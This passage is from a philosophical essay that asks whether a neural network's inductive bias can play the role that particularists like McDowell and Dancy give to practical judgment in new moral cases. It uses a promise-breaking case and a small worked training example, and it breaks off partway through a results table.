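# Inductive Bias and Practical Judgment in New Moral Cases

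## A new moral case that past cases do not settle

Moral particularism is a family of views on which moral thought does not depend on principles and people must judge cases one by one. The opposing family, moral generalism, holds that moral thought or moral truth does depend on principles. If particularists are right, people need something other than a rule when they meet a case unlike earlier ones. Particularists usually call this practical judgment, the capacity to see what a particular situation requires and to act on it where no rule dictates the answer. Inductive bias plays a similar role in machine learning, in which a computer program learns patterns from examples. The program must also handle cases that its examples leave open, and its inductive bias is whatever makes it adopt one generalization over others that fit the examples equally well. There is, however, a fairly direct argument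 against treating inductive bias as the machine's version of judgment.

The argument starts from a small example, a record of past moral cases that each have an agreed verdict. In every case judged wrong, someone broke a promise and someone got hurt, and in every case judged permissible, neither happened. In a new case, someone breaks a promise but nobody gets hurt.

In *Affect, Culture, and Morality, or Is It Wrong to Eat Your Dog?*, the psychologists Haidt, Koller and Dias (1993) put nearly this case to their subjects. A dying woman asks her son to promise that he will visit her grave every week. He loves her and promises. After her death he doesn't go, because he is very busy.

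Someone who had only the record to go on could not say whether the son did wrong. At least four generalizations fit every past case without a single error, and they come apart as soon as promise-breaking and harm do:

| An act is wrong when... | A promise broken, nobody hurt | Somebody hurt, no promise broken |
|---|---|---|
| it breaks a promise | wrong | permissible |
| it hurts someone | permissible | wrong |
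| it does both | permissible | permissible |
| it does either | wrong | wrong |

Most readers will want to reject the third row because it would let a person hurt others whenever no promise forbids it. That reaction is sensible, but it comes from what readers already know about hurting people, not from the record. The list could also include more than four rules. If every broken promise in the past cases was made to someone who was still alive when it was broken, then "an act is wrong when it breaks a promise to a living person" also fits the record, and under that rule the son's act is not wrong.

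A case is new, in the sense used here, if ways of judging that give the same verdicts on all past cases can give different verdicts on it. An unusual case isn't necessarily new. If someone breaks a promise to feed a pet iguana, and the owner comes home to find it dead and is miserable, the details may have no precedent, but the act is wrong under all four rows of the table.

Haidt and his colleagues interviewed 180 adults, who disagreed about the son. Thirty came from a richer group and thirty from a poorer group in each of three cities: Recife and Porto Alegre in Brazil, and Philadelphia. The researchers asked them to imagine one country where people often do what the son did and another where people never do, and to say whether both customs were all right. Overall, 42% said that one of the countries had a bad custom, which the researchers took as a sign that these participants saw breaking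 the promise as a universal moral wrong and not a breach of local convention. The share ranged from 20% among students in Philadelphia to 87% in the poorer group in Recife. Only 20% of all participants thought that anyone should stop or punish the son.

Some of this split may come from disagreement about the facts of the story. Although the researchers wrote it to be harmless, 23% of the adults thought the son might harm himself, mostly through guilt, and 11% saw harm to somebody else, mostly to the mother's spirit. But that can't be the whole explanation. Across the study's five harmless stories, the average share of people who saw a universal wrong was 44%. When Haidt and colleagues kept only the answers of people who had called a story both harmless and upsetting, the average rose to 47%.

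Philosophers also disagree about such promises. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Promises* (2008) describes theories on which a promise binds because of the expectations it creates in its recipient. A dead woman has no expectations, so a defender of such a theory must either accept that the son is not bound or find another basis for his obligation. On rival theories, the act of promising creates the obligation directly, which seems to leave the son bound, though some critics doubt that every version of these theories can cover the dead. In the mid-twentieth century, opponents of act utilitarianism, the view that the right act is the one with the best consequences, emphasized a similar case in which someone on a desert island makes a promise to a person who then dies.

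### What a principle would settle

The obvious way to settle an open case is to apply a principle, a general claim about what makes acts right or wrong. "Don't break your promises" is one, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* points out that people can mean two different things by it. On the absolute reading, every act of breaking a promise is wrong overall, so the son did wrong. On the contributory reading, breaking a promise counts against an act, but other facts may count in its favor. The son's broken promise then counts against what he did, but the principle doesn't determine how much it weighs against the demands of a crowded week. Some philosophers hope to rank such principles by importance, while others leave the weighing to judgment.

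So generalists also need judgment, to see whether a principle applies and exactly what it requires. Many generalists would add that a principle can explain why an act is wrong even if nobody consults it at the time. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism and Moral Generalism* (2016) compares this to the stock market, where "buy low and sell high" explains what success is but is useless as advice. Generalists insist that good moral thinking depends on principles in some way, and particularists deny it. The boldest particularists say that there are no defensible moral principles, while the more cautious say that there may be some but that rational moral thought doesn't depend on having them.

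Particularism is motivated partly by the poor record of attempts to write down moral principles. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Particularism* uses killing as its illustration. A principle against killing needs an exception for self-defense, but that exception needs its own limits, because self-defense can go much too far. Particularists expect the need for such revisions never to end. Hooker, a critic of particularism, reports in *Moral Particularism—Wrong and Bad* (1999) two thoughts that commonly draw philosophers to it: that the best decisions often come from sensitive people who attend closely to the details, and that no strictly ranked list of rules has so far been plausible. Particularists explain the failure of these lists by holism about reasons, the thesis that a feature that counts for an act in one case may count against it, or not at all, in another.

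Past cases are still useful to a particularist. Someone who has seen broken promises matter in earlier cases knows to look out for them, because a broken promise may well matter in a new case too, and should then check whether it does. A particularist objects only to concluding that it must matter in the new case because it mattered before.

The example of the son does not by itself favor either side. The record supports each row of the table equally well, so a generalist could not extract the right principle from the record alone, and a particularist would have no more to go on. Anyone who answers the new case relies on something the past cases did not supply, and the two camps disagree partly about what that is.

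### What a network does with the same record

A neural network is a mathematical structure of interconnected nodes, loosely inspired by the brain. Each connection has a strength, represented by a number called a weight. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes training as repeatedly updating these weights to improve the network's output.

To train a network on the promise record, a programmer would first turn each case into numbers, perhaps one for whether anybody broke a promise and another for whether anybody got hurt. The network takes these numbers as input. Each node adds up the numbers it receives, with the weights fixing how much each one counts, and passes on a result. The programmer reads the network's final number as "wrong" or "permissible". The weights usually start out more or less random, so the first verdicts are no better than guesses. A training procedure compares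 them with the verdicts in the record, shifts each weight a little in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this, often many times. The cases and their verdicts make up the training set. The procedure stops when almost no error remains. The trained model is the function that results from learning, as distinct from the procedure that produced it.

The models behind chatbots go through the same kind of process in stages and on an enormous scale. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), developers first expose a model to billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, which gives it a broad base of information. They then train it further, on specialized examples or by rewarding the outputs that people prefer. A chatbot that has to judge the son has therefore learned from far more than a list of cases about promises. Researchers have also trained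 networks directly on moral verdicts. In *Can Machines Learn Morality?*, Jiang, Hwang and colleagues (2021) trained a system named Delphi on people's everyday ethical judgments, such as that helping a friend is generally good but helping a friend spread fake news is not. They then tested it on situations it had not met.

Suppose the small network gets every case in the promise record right. It will still produce a verdict on the son, because a network gives some output for any input of the proper form. The training set does not determine that verdict, since it fits "wrong" and "permissible" equally well. Computer scientists call this underspecification, meaning that many learned functions fit the data equally well but give different outputs for other cases.

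*Distinguishing rule- and exemplar-based generalization in learning systems* (Dasgupta, Grant and Griffiths, 2021) describes a test with the same structure but no moral content. A learner sees a green diamond labeled "dax" and a purple circle labeled "fep", and must then name a green circle. It is a dax if color counts and a fep if shape counts. Both answers fit the examples, so the choice shows the learner's own leaning. People's tendency to sort objects by shape is well documented, so the researchers expected them to say "fep". For a machine, they measure the leaning by how far its answers depart from an even split. The son corresponds to the green circle, with promise-breaking in place of color and harm in place of shape.

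The leaning is the inductive bias. It depends on the network's architecture (how the nodes connect), the optimizer (the procedure that adjusts the weights), the initial weights and any earlier training.

### The argument against the analogy

People cope with new moral cases all the time. *When Is It Acceptable to Break the Rules?* (2022), a study of how people decide on exceptions, counts this flexibility among the most remarkable things about the human moral mind. Networks also return answers to new cases. The argument that the two are nevertheless doing different things has four steps:

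1. Practical judgment responds to reasons. A judge recognizes the considerations that count for or against an act, and changes the verdict when they change.
2. A judge can justify a verdict, that is, give the considerations that support it.
3. Inductive bias neither responds to reasons nor can justify anything.
4. So what settles a network's answer in a new case is not judgment. It is fixed, arbitrary behavior.

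Suppose a neighbor thinks the son did wrong, but then learns that his mother, a day before she died, told him to forget about the visits and look after his children. The neighbor withdraws her verdict because the mother had released him from the promise. This is the responsiveness in the first premise. If the neighbor had kept her verdict and someone had asked her why, she might have answered that he gave his word to a person who would never be able to hold him to it. Even if that answer is a poor one, it is a justification, because she offers it to support the verdict and not merely to report what caused it.

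If a network's bias leads it to condemn the son, an engineer may be able to trace the verdict to the network's initial weights or to how the programmer encoded the cases as numbers. This would explain the verdict completely but would not support it, because the bias was in place before the network received the son's case and would have been the same whatever could be said in his defence. *On the Computational Complexity of Ethics* (2023) raises a closely related doubt. It identifies the moral justification of inductive biases as a problem for machine moral learning, and questions whether systems that merely train on given data filtered through given biases can yield any genuine moral insight.

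In the conclusion, "arbitrary" means that something with no bearing on whether the verdict is right has settled it. This is a harsher criticism than calling the verdict contingent, which means only that it could have been otherwise. The neighbor's verdict is presumably contingent too, since the answers from Recife and Philadelphia suggest that she might well have thought differently had she grown up somewhere else.

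The argument's fourth step follows from the first three only if two further assumptions hold. The first is that nothing besides the bias settles a network's answer to a new case. The second, which is open to doubt, is that anything that neither responds to reasons nor provides justification is arbitrary. A bias toward promises over the color of the promiser's coat would do neither, yet it would favor a feature that plausibly bears on whether the son did wrong.

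There are three replies to the steps themselves. One is that inductive bias is the wrong thing to compare with judgment, because the bias belongs to the learning process, while the verdict on the son comes from the trained model. Likewise, we don't assess a human judge by asking whether her upbringing can justify itself.

Another reply is that the first premise sets a fair condition and that trained models may meet it. Railton (2020), in *Ethical Learning, Natural and Artificial*, describes sensitivity to ethical concerns as a robust, reliable capacity to detect ethically relevant features and respond to them appropriately. Researchers can test whether a model has such a capacity by changing the features of a case and observing the effect on its verdict.

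The remaining reply concerns the second premise and the human side of the comparison. Psychologists call it "moral dumbfounding" when people stubbornly, and with some puzzlement, maintain a moral verdict after they have run out of reasons for it. Researchers still dispute how real the effect is, and *The curious tale of Julie and Mark* re-examines it. But if human judges often cannot justify their verdicts, the second premise describes an ideal that many of them fail to meet, and a network's failure to meet it would not be enough to distinguish it from them.

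## Practical judgment as particularists describe it

Particularists often trace their idea of judgment to Aristotle. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Aristotle warned against expecting more exactness from ethics than the subject allows, held that moral generalizations are true only "for the most part", and thought that ethics ultimately concerns particular cases, where "judgment depends on perception". Perception here means more than eyesight, since a host can watch a guest grow uncomfortable and still not see that it is time to change the subject.

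Scholars disagree about whether Aristotle was a particularist. John McDowell built a modern account of judgment on Aristotle's remarks, and later particularists often cite it as an inspiration, although McDowell tends not to call himself a particularist. In *Virtue and Reason*, McDowell (1979) argues that a good person knows what to do by seeing situations in a distinctive way, and that nobody could write this knowledge down as a set of rules.

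### Kindness as a sensitivity

McDowell's example is kindness. A kind person reliably acts kindly when the situation requires it. A lioness reliably defends her cubs, too, but McDowell thinks we call her brave only by courtesy, because she acts from blind instinct. The kind person's reason for acting is that the situation requires it, so she must be aware of that requirement each time. McDowell therefore describes kindness as a reliable sensitivity to a certain sort of requirement. He compares this sensitivity to a perceptual capacity and counts what she recognizes through it as knowledge.

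On this account, a kind person need not have the word "kind" or any theory of the virtues, and may think of what she does simply as "the thing to do". But if she needs a further incentive to act, such as the prospect of a good reputation, her act is not an example of kindness.

Kindness in this sense is also more than gentleness. A manager who gives a promotion to whichever applicant would be most upset to miss it is gentle with someone's feelings, but another applicant may have had a right to the job. McDowell holds that a genuine virtue leads only to right conduct, so a kind person must be able to tell when a right matters more than a feeling. She therefore needs the sensitivity that belongs to fairness as well. Since any virtue might bear on a situation, McDowell concludes that nobody fully has one without having them all, and that what we call separate virtues are aspects of a single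 sensitivity. Presumably few people, if any, meet this standard.

McDowell also denies that this sensitivity works by weighing reasons. When a brave person stands her ground, she doesn't conclude that the reasons for staying outweigh the danger. Once she sees that courage requires her to stay, the danger is no reason at all to run. McDowell says the requirement "silences" it. The size of the risk still matters earlier, because it helps determine whether courage requires her to stay.

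### The pupil who writes 1004

McDowell finds it quite implausible that any adult moral outlook could be captured in general rules that a person combines with the facts of a case to deduce what to do. However carefully someone wrote down such rules, cases would turn up in which applying them mechanically struck her as wrong, even though she had not changed her mind about anything. So if kindness is knowledge, on his view what the kind person knows is unlikely to be a set of rules.

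This is an appeal to experience more than an argument, and a generalist could reply that we haven't found the right code yet. McDowell thinks people keep looking for one because they believe nobody can act rationally and consistently without following some rule that could be put into words. He spends most of his effort attacking that belief, using an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein in which there plainly is a rule.

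A teacher tells a pupil to keep adding 2. The pupil continues correctly from 2 to 1000, then writes 1004, 1008, and doesn't see any mistake even when the teacher tries to explain it. Everything the pupil did up to 1000, including saying "I'm adding 2 each time", fits the odd continuation as well as the normal one. It therefore could not have shown whether the pupil had the kind of understanding we imagine, which would produce 1002 mechanically. The teacher is in the same position as someone who has only the record of broken promises, which fitted four different rules.

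McDowell thinks we are entitled to our confidence that pupils will write 1002 after 1000. But he argues that appealing to an inner mechanism does nothing to support this confidence, since our evidence for the mechanism is the same finite stretch of behavior from which we could have formed the expectation directly.

He then changes the example. A second pupil reaches 1000 and writes 1002, 1004, so a teacher who marked only the numbers would find no mistake. But the pupil feels detached from what he is doing. Writing these numbers no longer strikes him as going on in the same way, and he feels as if "a sheer habit has usurped his reason".

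McDowell uses the second pupil to answer someone who would replace the inner clockwork with physiology. He allows that a good theory of the nervous system might well give us grounds to predict the numbers people write. But he thinks we also expect people to see what they write as the correct way to continue, and a prediction about their behavior leaves that out. McDowell doesn't explain how anyone other than the pupil could detect the difference. Still, the example commits him to the view that correct answers, however many, are not enough for an exercise of reason.

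### Shared responses and sparse teaching

McDowell uses a passage from the philosopher Stanley Cavell to explain what our confidence rests on, if not an inner mechanism. We learn a word in certain contexts, and other people then expect us to carry it over into new ones. We mostly carry it over in the same way because we share interests and feelings, a sense of humor, and a sense of what is outrageous, what is similar to what, and what counts as a rebuke or as forgiveness. Neither a grasp of universals nor a book of rules guarantees this agreement. Cavell, following Wittgenstein, calls what we share our "forms of life", and says that human speech and community rest on nothing more than this, but nothing less.

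Cavell finds it terrifying that following a rule depends on a shared sense of similarity, and McDowell compares the thought to vertigo. People escape the vertigo by imagining that rules run ahead of them like rails. McDowell considers this a consoling myth even in arithmetic, because a person needs that shared sense to recognize that 1002 comes after 1000 when adding 2. In a moral dispute, arguments may run out until one side can only say "But don't you see?" A critic will say that in such a case, either a hidden rule would settle the matter or there is no correct answer. McDowell replies that the critic is holding ethics to a standard that arithmetic doesn't meet either.

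He concedes that mathematics has no hard cases of this kind, whereas in ethics people share the relevant responses only in part. The son who stopped visiting his mother's grave is a good example, because the answers from Recife and Philadelphia differed widely. When two groups respond differently, an appeal to shared responses can't show which group is right. Even if they responded the same way, their verdict might be no less arbitrary.

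McDowell uses the same background to explain how people learn. Someone shows a pupil what to do in a few instances and talks a little about why, without stating a universal principle, and the pupil goes on to new instances without further advice. In his view, given a common human nature and shared forms of life, a little teaching can alter and enrich a person's sensitivity to similarities between situations. He argues that supposing the pupil has picked up an unstated rule doesn't make this learning less remarkable, because the pupil would then have to guess the right universal formula from the same meager instruction, which is, if anything, harder to explain.

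That describes the result more than it explains how it comes about, and McDowell admits that he hardly discusses how people acquire virtue. But it does give human nature and shared life the role that inductive bias has in a network.

### Seeing which fact matters

A person who cares about her friends learns that one of them is in trouble and would welcome comfort, so she misses a pleasant party to talk to him. McDowell points out that her concern and her knowledge of his trouble would explain what she did equally well if she had thought that, all things considered, she ought to be somewhere else. Showing that she acted from virtue also requires explaining why this concern moved her rather than another that might have.

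McDowell says that she saw one fact, her friend's trouble, as the salient one. Her whole conception of how to live, together with all the facts that might have mattered, made that fact stand out, and the fact then engaged her concern for her friend. He can't get the answer from a fixed ranking of concerns, because he has ruled out rankings along with other codes. In the case of the grave, two neighbors could agree on every fact and still disagree about what the son should have done, if one saw his promise as salient and the other his crowded week.

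McDowell says that seeing a case properly can take effort, and that one person can help another do it by describing the case skilfully or by bringing up the point of the disputed concept. He counts these as arguments, even though they don't compel agreement as a proof does. He also recommends humility, because selfish fantasy distorts what people see.

### How one feature can count in different ways

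Jonathan Dancy, who has defended an especially radical form of particularism, adds an account, based on holism about reasons, of how the features of a case work. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example of holism, the fact that a remark would be funny may be a reason to make it, a reason not to make it, or no reason either way.

The difference comes from other features of the context. If the audience will appreciate the joke, their receptiveness is an enabler, which means it allows the humor to count as a reason without being part of that reason. If the joke is offensive, the offensiveness may be a defeater, which stops the humor from counting at all, whereas a reason that is merely outweighed still counts for a little. Other features only change a reason's strength, as when an unduly somber mood makes it more worthwhile to say something funny.

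Promises work in a similar way. In a Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, Dancy says that my promise may be a reason to do what I said I would. The fact that nobody forced me to promise is not itself a reason to do it, but if I had been forced, my promise would not have given me that reason. When the dying mother told her son to forget about the visits, her words would naturally count as a defeater. Dancy also asks what someone should do if she has promised not to keep her next three promises.

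Dancy thinks reasons for belief behave this way too. That something looks red is normally a reason to believe it is red. But if I know I have taken a drug that makes blue things look red and red things look blue, its looking red is a reason to believe it is blue. So he sees holism as a fact about reasons in general and asks why morality should be the exception.

Generalists have two main ways to resist. One is to say that the examples give only part of each reason. Väyrynen (2011), in *Moral Particularism*, describes how the full reason to fix someone's bike might be that I freely made an informed promise to fix it, that fixing it is not itself wrong, and so on. A reason specified this fully is much less likely to count for an act in one case and against it in another. Dancy objects that the longer version guarantees that it contains a reason, but that the reason itself is still just that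 I promised. It is hard to see how examples could settle this, because the two sides disagree about what the reason is in each example.

The other way is to accept holism and write the exceptions into the principle. "That an act gives pleasure is a reason to do it, unless the pleasure is sadistic" is a principle, yet it lets pleasure count in one case and not in another. This reply seems to show that holism doesn't by itself rule out principles. Particularists answer that if reasons vary with context, it would be a "cosmic accident" for them to vary in a way that principles could capture. Generalists reply that this depends on what moral properties are.

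### What an experienced judge knows

Dancy compares moral experience to knowing the word "and". Someone who knew only that "and" joins two statements would not understand a parent who found a child downstairs in the middle of the night and said, "And what do you think you are doing?" Competent speakers understand the question at once, without comparing it to a standard use, because they know a range of things that "and" can do. Similarly, a person who understands cruelty knows a range of differences that an act's cruelty can make, and this lets her recognize new ones. Smith (2006) notes in *Particularism, Perception and Judgement* that Dancy still allows a principle to serve as a "reminder" of the sort of importance a property can have.

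Particularists have used two models for this kind of knowledge. On the perceptual model, which McDowell's account suggests, an experienced person can just see that a situation merits a certain response. Generalists point out that a fluent speaker can also just see that a sentence is ungrammatical, although grammar may well have rules. The model also has trouble with acts that nobody has performed yet. We often know that an act would be wrong, and we need to know this before acting, when there is no act to see.

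The skill model starts from a person's ability to classify acts, reason about them and carry out a decision. In an early book, Dancy called the virtuous person's skill a "contentless ability" to discern what matters when it matters. Many sympathizers want a fuller account. The skill could be compared to riding a bicycle, but that leaves out how much reasoning goes into good conduct. Competence with a concept is a closer comparison, and it fits McDowell's use of the number series. But if no rule fully captures any concept, then particularism is true of arithmetic as well, and it no longer describes anything special about morality.

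### Whether anyone could learn "right" without a pattern

The most direct challenge to all this concerns learning. Jackson, Pettit and Smith (2000), in *Ethical Particularism and Patterns*, start from the way that verdicts depend on descriptive facts. We hear that someone broke a promise and think the act wrong. We then learn that it saved a life and think it right, until we learn that many more people died as a result and return to our first verdict. As Tsu (2012), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, reconstructs it, their argument against particularism goes like this:

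1. People who have learned the word "right" can apply it correctly to cases they have never met.
2. They learned it from a finite number of examples.
3. The best explanation is that right acts have something in common, describable in non-moral terms, and that learners latch onto it.
4. So there is a pattern among right acts, and it could in principle be stated as a moral principle.

The common element need not be simple. Wittgenstein thought that games have nothing in common beyond overlapping similarities. Jackson and his co-authors answer that if some games share one feature, others a second and others a third, then all of them share the feature of having at least one of the three. A learner could pick up a long disjunction of this kind without being able to state it.

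Tsu collects several replies, nearly all of them aimed at the third step. Jay Garfield argues that a pattern must be fairly short and clear for people with limited minds to learn it, so it is odd that nobody has stated it. Another reply draws on the psychologist Eleanor Rosch, whose subjects took longer to identify penguins as birds than to identify robins as birds. She explained this by saying that people learn the features of typical members of a category rather than something every member shares. Dancy has used Rosch's work against the argument and has also appealed to neural networks. John Horty's work on default reasoning suggests a similar picture. Someone who knows about birds infers that Tweety flies, then withdraws the inference on hearing that Tweety is a penguin.

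A reply in McDowell's spirit locates the pattern in the people who use the concept. Tsu imagines an elderly man in colorful clothes who dances for his aged parents. A Chinese observer would recognize this as filial piety, but an outsider might watch several such performances, identify exactly what they have in common, and still not understand why they count as filial piety.

These replies show that the third step is not the only available explanation, but they don't show that there is no pattern. Typical features and defaults are also regularities of a kind, though looser than the ones generalists want. McDowell's remarks on teaching raise a further difficulty for the argument. Even if all right acts share a complicated feature, the finite examples will also fit many other complicated features. The existence of the pattern would therefore not explain why learners pick up that pattern rather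 than another, and any explanation would have to mention something about the learners.

Jackson and his co-authors have a second argument, which does not depend on learning. They say that words apply to things because of how those things are. If right acts had nothing in common at the descriptive level, applying the word "right" would be arbitrary. This is why we ask people who oppose contraception as unnatural to explain why they don't also oppose spectacles. Tsu replies that we apply "jade" consistently to two minerals, jadeite and nephrite, that differ in structure and chemistry. Tsu adds that whether two things count as similar depends on how one measures similarity. This second point is stronger, because the jade example requires memorizing only two minerals, while the list of right acts has no end.

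### Whether wisdom needs a patterned world

Sean McKeever and Michael Ridge grant holism for the sake of argument and try to derive principles from moral knowledge. As Väyrynen explains their reasoning, it starts from a claim particularists accept, that a wrong act is always wrong because of its other features. To know that the act is wrong, a person must be sensitive to those features. If holism is true, she must also be sensitive to whether the enablers are present and the defeaters absent, and to anything that might defeat a defeater. A human being couldn't do this if the list of such factors were endless. But people do sometimes know that an act is wrong, so the list must be finite, and a principle could state it.

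In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Ridge and McKeever argue that knowing about one particular case presupposes only default principles about what counts as a reason when nothing interferes. Practical wisdom, they argue, presupposes a complete set of principles without exceptions. They take such wisdom to include a capacity to reach moral knowledge reliably in a full range of novel circumstances. The wise person's reliability requires at least an implicit grasp of these principles, though they don't claim that she consults them or deduces anything from them.

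Critics have raised several objections to the argument. Mark Schroeder objects that we regularly gain knowledge in other areas without principles. Alan Thomas suspects that the argument sets the bar for knowledge too high by requiring a person to rule out every possible defeater. His complaint seems fair, since I can know that the milk is fresh without ruling out every strange thing that might have happened to it. Väyrynen argues that suitably hedged principles would be enough.

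Uri Leibowitz concedes the most in his answer. He treats moral wisdom as a skill that ranges widely but can fail in utterly novel circumstances. If so, no wise person has the unlimited reliability that the complete set of principles was supposed to explain. But particularists appeal to judgment because rules fail in unforeseen cases, and Leibowitz concedes that judgment can fail as well. How much this weakens their position depends on how strange a case must be before the skill fails. The son's case is new, but broken promises, grief and busy weeks are all familiar, so the concession doesn't imply that a skilled judge would fail there.

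### Whether particularists can still speak of reasons

Berker (2007) argues in *Particular Reasons* that someone who accepts two particularist claims together can no longer explain what a reason is. On the usual picture, the ordinary facts about an act give rise to reasons for and against it, and those reasons together make it right or wrong. Particularists claim that the reasons a given fact gives rise to vary with context, which is called holism, and that no finite formula describes how reasons combine to make an act right or wrong.

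As an analogy from physics, suppose that the force one particle exerts on another could vanish or reverse whenever a third particle moved, and that there were no formula for combining separate forces into a total. It would then be unclear what we meant by saying that one particle was pulling on another.

Berker considers several definitions of a reason. On one, a reason is a feature that would settle the matter if it were the only relevant one. A feature that meets this definition in one context meets it in every context, so the definition would make holism false. On another, a reason is a feature whose removal would make the act less right. But under holism, removing one feature can change how all the others count, so the comparison doesn't isolate what that feature contributed.

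A reason for an act might instead be something that pushes the act toward being right. Berker gives each feature a number, positive if it is a reason for the act and negative if it is a reason against, and a higher total makes the act more likely to be the right one. If the first feature scores −3 and the second +2, ordinary addition gives a total of −1. Without the first feature the total would be 2, so that feature counted against the act. But if the rule squares the first score before adding, the total is 11, and the supposed reason against the act has pushed it toward being right. To exclude such rules, particularists would have to know that reasons combine in something like the ordinary way. Berker doubts that they can know this while denying that any finite formula describes how reasons combine.

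Dancy's solution is that a reason favors the act itself. He distinguishes favoring an act from making it right, and he thinks a person can act on a reason without first judging that she ought to. Berker objects that "favors" is then an empty metaphor. Dancy can answer that some notions are too basic to define, but this will not satisfy anyone who doubts that the notion of favoring makes sense.

Berker also suggests that particularists might do better to abandon the framework of weights and balances. McDowell had already partly done so. He speaks of reasons, but his virtuous person doesn't add them up, because the salient fact silences competing considerations. So the objection is more serious for Dancy's account of reasons than for McDowell's account of judgment.

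### What something needs in order to have judgment

McDowell's account, with Dancy's holism added, sets several conditions for practical judgment:

- It reliably gets right what situations require, including situations that its teaching did not cover.
- It acts because the situation requires it, and is aware of the requirement. Instinct and the hope of a reward are not enough.
- It picks out the fact that matters in the case at hand, and can recognize that the same fact counts differently, or not at all, elsewhere.
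- It sees its answer as the correct way to go on. The pupil who writes 1002 out of mere habit fails this condition.
- It can come to see a case differently when someone describes it better or offers an argument, even one that falls short of proof.

McDowell does not require a judge to state a rule, name the virtue she is exercising, think the matter through beforehand or find every case easy. The first, third and fifth conditions concern what a judge does, so an observer could look for them in her verdicts. The second and fourth concern how things are from her point of view, and an observer may never be able to tell from her verdicts alone whether she meets them.

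It is less clear whether a judge must share a human form of life. McDowell uses this shared life to explain how people come to agree on new cases after so little teaching, and something that isn't human might conceivably acquire the same sensitivity in another way. But he also says that only our own involvement in this "whirl of organism" lets us understand our words as having the force they do. If that holds for moral words, then sharing in human life is part of judgment itself, and something that doesn't share in it could match a kind person's every verdict and still lack her knowledge.

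## Inductive bias and how it fixes a network's answer

Inductive bias does for a neural network what human nature and a shared life do for McDowell's pupils. The idea goes back to the computer scientist Tom Mitchell, who in 1980 defined bias as whatever leads a learner to prefer one generalization to another, "other than strict consistency with the instances". Gordon and Desjardins quote this definition in a survey of research on bias selection and then broaden it.

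Mitchell defines bias as anything other than the examples themselves that leads a learner to one generalization rather than another. Bias in this sense is not prejudice, and it need not be a mistake. It can be a programmer's deliberate decision or a random number that nobody chose.

### Why data alone are not enough

David Wolpert and Cullen Schaffer proved the no-free-lunch theorems in the 1990s. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate them with bowls of oatmeal, each of which is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight kinds. After someone has tasted six of them, there are still four possibilities for the other two, since each may be tasty or not.

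The promise record has the same structure on a smaller scale. Two yes-or-no features make four kinds of case. The record covers cases with both a broken promise and harm, and cases with neither, but leaves the other two kinds open. The four rows of the earlier table give the possible verdicts on these open kinds. Suppose a learner adopts the first row, on which breaking a promise is what makes an act wrong. If that row is correct, the learner gets both open kinds right. If the second row is correct, it gets both wrong, and if the third or fourth is correct, it gets one right. Whichever row a learner adopts, one of the four possibilities makes it right on both kinds, one makes it wrong on both, and two make it right on one. So if all four rows are equally likely, every learner can expect to get half of the open cases right, no better than tossing a coin.

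Wolpert concluded that all learning algorithms are equivalent on average. Sterkenburg and Grünwald reject this conclusion because it depends on treating the possibilities as equally likely. That amounts to assuming that the odds on any unseen case are still fifty-fifty, however many cases a learner has seen. Nobody could learn anything in such a world, and they find no good reason to think that we live in one.

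They defend the weaker claim that, for any learner that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and a different learner does well. This claim needs no assumption about which situations are likely. For example, if the second row is correct, a learner that adopts the first row fails on both open kinds of case, while one that adopts the second succeeds on both. Every such learner therefore has a bias that suits some situations and not others, and without any bias it could only repeat the verdicts in its record.

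The theorems apply only to formal procedures that fix a conclusion for every possible set of data. Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that this excludes methods with irreducibly informal elements, which may include everyday human reasoning. So nobody can use the theorems to prove that a human judge has an inductive bias, although the judge who has only the promise record faces the same four rows.

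Some biases work better than others in practice, despite the no-free-lunch theorems. *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023) argues that the problems people care about share a lot of structure, and that the biases of neural networks fit this structure well. The best bias varies from task to task. Teney, Peyrard and Abbasnejad (2022), in *Predicting is not Understanding*, note that a program for recognizing birds should use shape and ignore the background, since a bird may appear on a city street. For traffic signs, it may make sense to prioritize color over shape.

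### The promise record with two weights

A very small network is enough to show where a bias can come from. It has one input for a broken promise, one for harm, and a weight for each. It multiplies each input by its weight and adds the results to get a score. The programmer wants a score of 1 for the wrong acts in the record and 0 for the permissible ones, and will read any score above 0.5 as "wrong" and any below 0.5 as "permissible".

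Suppose the programmer codes a broken promise as 1, harm as 1, and the absence of either as 0. The permissible cases then score 0 whatever the weights are, so they have no effect on training. The wrong cases score the sum of the two weights. Any pair of weights that adds up to 1 therefore fits the record perfectly, and there are infinitely many such pairs.

Gradient descent, the standard training method, picks one of them. At each step, it reduces the squared error by changing each weight in proportion to the remaining error and that weight's input. If both weights start at 0 and the programmer uses a step size of 0.1, training on one wrong case moves both to 0.2, then 0.32, then 0.392, and eventually 0.5. The son broke a promise and hurt nobody, so his score is 0.5, exactly on the threshold. The network gives no verdict until the programmer decides how to handle ties.

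Now suppose the programmer codes a broken promise as 2, perhaps because the form had a scale for how solemn the promise was. The larger input makes the promise weight move twice as far as the harm weight at each step. Training ends with a promise weight of 0.4 and a harm weight of 0.2, which fits the record, since 2 × 0.4 + 0.2 = 1. The son scores 0.8, so his act counts as wrong. If the programmer codes harm as 2 instead, the promise weight ends at 0.2 and the harm weight at 0.4. The son then scores 0.2, and his act counts as permissible.

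The starting weights can have the same effect. When both features have the code 1, each step adds the same amount to both weights, so the gap between them never changes. Starting weights of 0.6 for promises and −0.2 for harm add up to 0.4. Training raises each by 0.3, to 0.9 and 0.1, and the son scores 0.9. If the starting weights are swapped, he scores 0.1. A computer that drew both starting weights at random from the same range would produce "wrong" in about half of its runs.

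In all these versions, the scores for the two open kinds of case add up to 1. Apart from ties, one must therefore be wrong and the other permissible, so the network can only reach the first two rows of the earlier table. This restriction comes from the architecture. The programmer can reach the third row by adding a third input that is 1 only when an act both breaks a promise and hurts someone. If all three weights start at zero, each ends at one third, so neither feature alone is enough to make an act wrong. If the third input is instead 1 when an act does at least one of these things, each feature alone scores two thirds, which gives the fourth row.

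| Set-up | Final weights (promise, harm, any third input) | Promise broken, nobody hurt | Somebody hurt, no promise broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both coded 1, starting from zero | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.5 (tie) | 0.5 (tie) |
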